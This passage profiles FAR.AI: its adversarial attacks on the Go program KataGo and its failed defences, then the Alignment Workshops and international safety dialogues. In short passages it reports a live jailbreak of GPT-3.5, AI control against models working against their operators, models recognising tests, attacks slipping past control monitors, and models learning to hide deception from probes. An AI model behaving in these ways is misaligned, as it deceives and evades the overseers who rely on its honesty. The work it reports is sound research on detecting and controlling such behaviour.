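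Wu had already begun the first defence. From December 2022 he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing cyclic groups. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues resumed that adversary's training and it started winning again. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Wu added examples of both new attacks in February 2024, but another cyclic adversary still beat the version from that May.

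For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but was still vulnerable to the last one, and to a new one that had not taken part.

The third defence tested Wu's theory about the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that it had learned a local method of judging whether a group was safe, and that this method failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals but was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

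| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023) | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
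| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The arms race was the most effective defence. The new adversary needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power to win at 512 visits, but it could not sustain this when the defender searched further. None of the defences made KataGo as robust as a human player. A known attack was easy to stop, but the defences did not protect against rings of a slightly different shape, which a human would handle in the same way.

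The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes. They proposed using less computing power to find new attacks, since the attacks in the arms race had taken 18 times as much as the defence. They also suggested training against more varied opponents.

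By then the Go research had moved out of Berkeley, and none of the five authors listed it as an affiliation. Gleave, Tom Tseng and Euan McLean worked for FAR.AI, which supported them from its unrestricted funds, while Pelrine and Wang had outside grants. FAR.AI had also set up its own computing cluster, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*.

In the same 2023 report, FAR.AI asked whether superhuman systems would be vulnerable to "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a language model's safeguards. By 2026 its robustness work had grown into testing those safeguards.

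## The Alignment Workshops and other meetings

FAR.AI began organising meetings because it thought too few people worked on AI safety. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, it argued that the field needed "not just more productive contributors, but also more contributors". It looked for new contributors mainly among machine learning researchers. It wanted to tell them about recent safety work, introduce them to possible collaborators and keep them involved afterwards.

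Gleave had already organised several such events while at CHAI. According to his curriculum vitae, he helped run a social event on AI safety at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2019. In 2022 and 2023, he helped organise CHAI's own workshops and a symposium on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

CHAI's workshop had much in common with the meetings FAR.AI later ran. The 2023 workshop ran for three days in June at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, participants had a guest list, a tool for booking one-to-one conversations and a room for discussions they organised themselves. They could use what they heard, but needed permission to say who had said it. Many small research meetings work this way, so the similarity is only weak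 evidence that FAR.AI copied CHAI.

### From San Francisco to New Orleans

FAR.AI did not start the Alignment Workshops. The first took place in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023, with 80 machine learning researchers. FAR.AI's page on the event, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, credits researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University with organising it.

FAR.AI now lists the San Francisco workshop among its past events, but it did not count it at the time. In December 2023 it reported organising two workshops that year, the International Dialogue on AI Safety and the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, with about 150 participants in total. Including the San Francisco workshop would have brought the total to well over 200.

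Some of the speakers in San Francisco made the basic case for worrying about AI. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened with a talk on confronting the possibility of AGI, and Paul Christiano explained how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover. Gleave later recalled sensing some hesitation about Sutskever's argument. GPT-4 came out about two weeks after the talks, and its abilities surprised Gleave too.

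FAR.AI hosted the second workshop in New Orleans on 10 and 11 December 2023, immediately before NeurIPS, when many of the researchers it wanted to reach would be travelling there anyway. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports 149 participants from companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies. More than 500 people came to an evening social event. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the workshop, about $1,100 per participant, though the grant may not have covered the whole cost.

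The San Francisco organisers had put out a form for machine learning researchers who wanted to attend later workshops, and FAR.AI also takes expressions of interest this way. Tan does not explain how FAR.AI chose the New Orleans participants. She mentions "positive feedback" but gives no survey results.

The programme had a keynote, 12 longer talks and 25 short ones. In his own talk, *AGI Safety*, Gleave introduced its four themes:

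- Oversight means specifying what an AI system should and should not do.
- Robustness means making sure it still does this in unfamiliar situations or under attack.
- Interpretability means studying the inside of a model to find out why it fails.
- Governance, as he used the word, means setting technical safety standards and getting developers to follow them.

The first two are close to the two halves of his thesis. Gleave warned against pursuing robustness without oversight, because a robust system with the wrong aim would pursue it reliably. He used the attack on KataGo to show that even a superhuman program could have a simple flaw.

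Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave the keynote on quantitative safety guarantees. Sam Bowman presented tests in which having two AI models argue opposite sides of a question helped human judges reach more accurate conclusions. Zico Kolter bypassed GPT-3.5's safeguards live on stage and got it to explain how to hotwire a car. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI models.

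Gleave named Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, as a co-organiser of the workshop. The workshop was useful for recruitment, and Gleave ended his talk by asking the audience to refer job candidates to FAR.AI.

### The International Dialogue on AI Safety

Two months before New Orleans, in October 2023, FAR.AI ran a much smaller meeting with a political purpose. The first International Dialogue on AI Safety brought together scientists from China, North America and Europe at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Stuart Russell convened it with Bengio and two computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. FAR.AI wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it had organised and facilitated the event in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. FAR.AI and CHAI, both based in Berkeley, were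 therefore linked as institutions as well as through their researchers' personal ties.

The participants produced a joint statement, which appeared with 19 signatories in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They warned that AI might threaten human existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. They also called for "red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. Gleave's examples were a system causing a death and a system trying to copy itself without human help.

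The signatories' most specific demand was for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Gleave signed the statement, and FAR.AI is the kind of organisation that would receive such funding.

Gleave thought the meeting weakened a common argument for racing ahead, namely that if careful developers don't build advanced AI first, someone less careful will. Prominent Chinese scientists were worried too, which made him "very optimistic" about an international agreement. But scientists who agree to attend a safety meeting are not a random sample, and they cannot commit their governments.

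CHAI published the statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI safety. Gleave took this as a sign of demand for safety research and standards. The statement came too late to influence the declaration much.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the first dialogue, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. Heide also co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people planning such meetings. It draws on earlier events and on research into "track II" diplomacy, in which people without official authority discuss problems between their countries. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear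 weapons, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties. The first dialogue produced recommendations, a much earlier step than a treaty.

The Safe AI Forum began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, which had itself started under fiscal sponsorship a year earlier. Further dialogues followed in Beijing and Venice. The forum became independent in stages, first obtaining charitable status and then gradually taking over its own activities. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the forum's independence to the second half of 2024, and its *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the process was complete. Gleave joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

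### FAR.Labs

To help the field, FAR.AI also opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, in March 2023. By the end of the year it had about 40 members, including FAR.AI's own staff, the research group AI Impacts, the training programme MATS and several independent researchers. FAR.AI wanted young organisations there to share knowledge and support one another, and it ran a weekly seminar with outside speakers. Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 for the office. In 2023 a three-person operations team ran FAR.Labs, produced the workshops and supported FAR.AI's research.

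### The workshops since 2023

FAR.AI has run the Alignment Workshop six more times since New Orleans, usually alongside one of the three big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The dates below match its list of *Past Events*, and the attendance figures are FAR.AI's own.

| Place | Date | Participants | Nearby conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | none |
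| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | none |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | over 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | over 200 | none |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | nearly 200 | ICML |

Gleave's four themes have lasted, but the talks on them have changed. In 2024 speakers spent more time on how to test and contain dangerous models. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) describes a talk on DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. Nicholas Carlini also told the Vienna audience that a decade of research and thousands of papers on adversarial attacks had achieved very little, and he urged alignment researchers to choose their problems more carefully. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) describes the next workshop, where Buck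 Shlegeris presented "AI control". This means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is working against its operators, much as a company guards against a disloyal employee.

By 2025, speakers could show some of the feared behaviour in real models. Owain Evans described training language models to write insecure code, after which they gave harmful answers to innocent questions on other subjects, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). In San Francisco, Ajeya Cotra had warned that a model's awareness of its own situation would make safety hard to measure. Nearly three years later, Marius Hobbhahn presented the rates at which models recognised that they were being tested. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) gives these as 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK AI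 Security Institute reported on attempts to control untrusted models, in which attacks still succeeded 6% of the time when the monitor's false alarm rate was limited to 1%.

The 2026 workshops focused more on standards and the institutions that might enforce them. In London, Gleave argued that the main obstacle to coordination was the lack of a shared definition of a safe system, not of technical solutions. Two officials from the EU AI Office explained how developers would have to follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). In Seoul, Gleave called for a technical standard that would assure a system's safety with more than 99% confidence.

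The Seoul speakers also showed that such a standard was far off. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes work by Chris Cundy of FAR.AI on "probes", which read signs of deception from a model's internal state. Penalising a model more heavily for what the probe detected mostly taught it to hide the deception. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a simpler example. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking, so the three-point difference understated a large improvement.

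The series has also become more international. The Seoul programme committee included researchers from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in Shanghai, and some speakers came from Alibaba and Tsinghua.

FAR.AI now also runs more specialised meetings, often with partners. These have included conferences on AI control in London and Berkeley, two for policymakers in Washington, and a workshop for journalists. In May 2026 it held a meeting on how to verify what AI developers are doing.

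### Evidence that the meetings change research

There is little published evidence for FAR.AI's claim that its events guide research priorities. Tan called the New Orleans workshop a catalyst that brought alignment "into the mainstream". Gleave's own talk there makes that hard to believe, because he told the audience that leading AI developers had been starting safety teams since 2016 and that several of their chief executives had signed a public warning about the dangers earlier in 2023.

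The testimonials on FAR.AI's website are not independent either. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind calls the workshop her "go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas calls it the most productive academic event per unit of time that he has attended. Both have served on the workshop's programme committees. The third is from Bengio, who has given three of the keynotes.

The change in subjects doesn't show whether the workshops influenced the field, since a workshop would follow the field's interests either way. In April 2024 a specialised FAR.AI meeting brought together scientists interested in quantitative safety guarantees, and it led them to write a position paper. But according to FAR.AI, the scientists had already reached similar views independently, so the meeting probably did more to combine their work than to change its direction.

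*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a participant's account of the London workshop, gives a better idea of how a meeting can affect research. The writer, who had come from physics and industry, was working on how to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or merely stopped revealing it. Over two days, other researchers questioned the choice of method, one gave feedback as detailed as a paper review, and another suggested a possible collaboration. This is one person's experience, written in the same month as the workshop. The writer had already entered the field through a fellowship, so the workshop helped improve a project but did not bring the writer into safety work.

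FAR.AI could test its influence more directly by following up with applicants. If those it invited later did more safety research than similar applicants it turned away, that would be fairly good evidence of influence, which a satisfaction survey would not provide.

The selection also raises a problem for FAR.AI's original aim. The London participant estimated that FAR.AI invited only about 15% of applicants from the same fellowship programme. A high bar makes sense if the goal is to persuade established machine learning researchers, but it excludes many people who already want to contribute. It may also favour familiar views. Stephen Casper, for example, is a productive researcher with new work to present and has spoken at all seven workshops since San Francisco, but he did not need recruiting.

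Keeping the meetings selective may have benefits. The London participant thought the high bar created trust and made senior researchers more willing to talk to a newcomer. Privacy may help in the same way. According to the event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, conversations there were off the record by default, which presumably makes it easier for company employees to speak frankly.

FAR.AI publishes recordings of many talks for people who did not attend, and about 250 researchers came to an open social event in Vienna. It also invites speakers who disagree with the field's usual assumptions. In London, Christopher Summerfield argued that research on scheming by AI models may be circular, and Zhijing Jin criticised safety researchers for neglecting democratic values and social harms.
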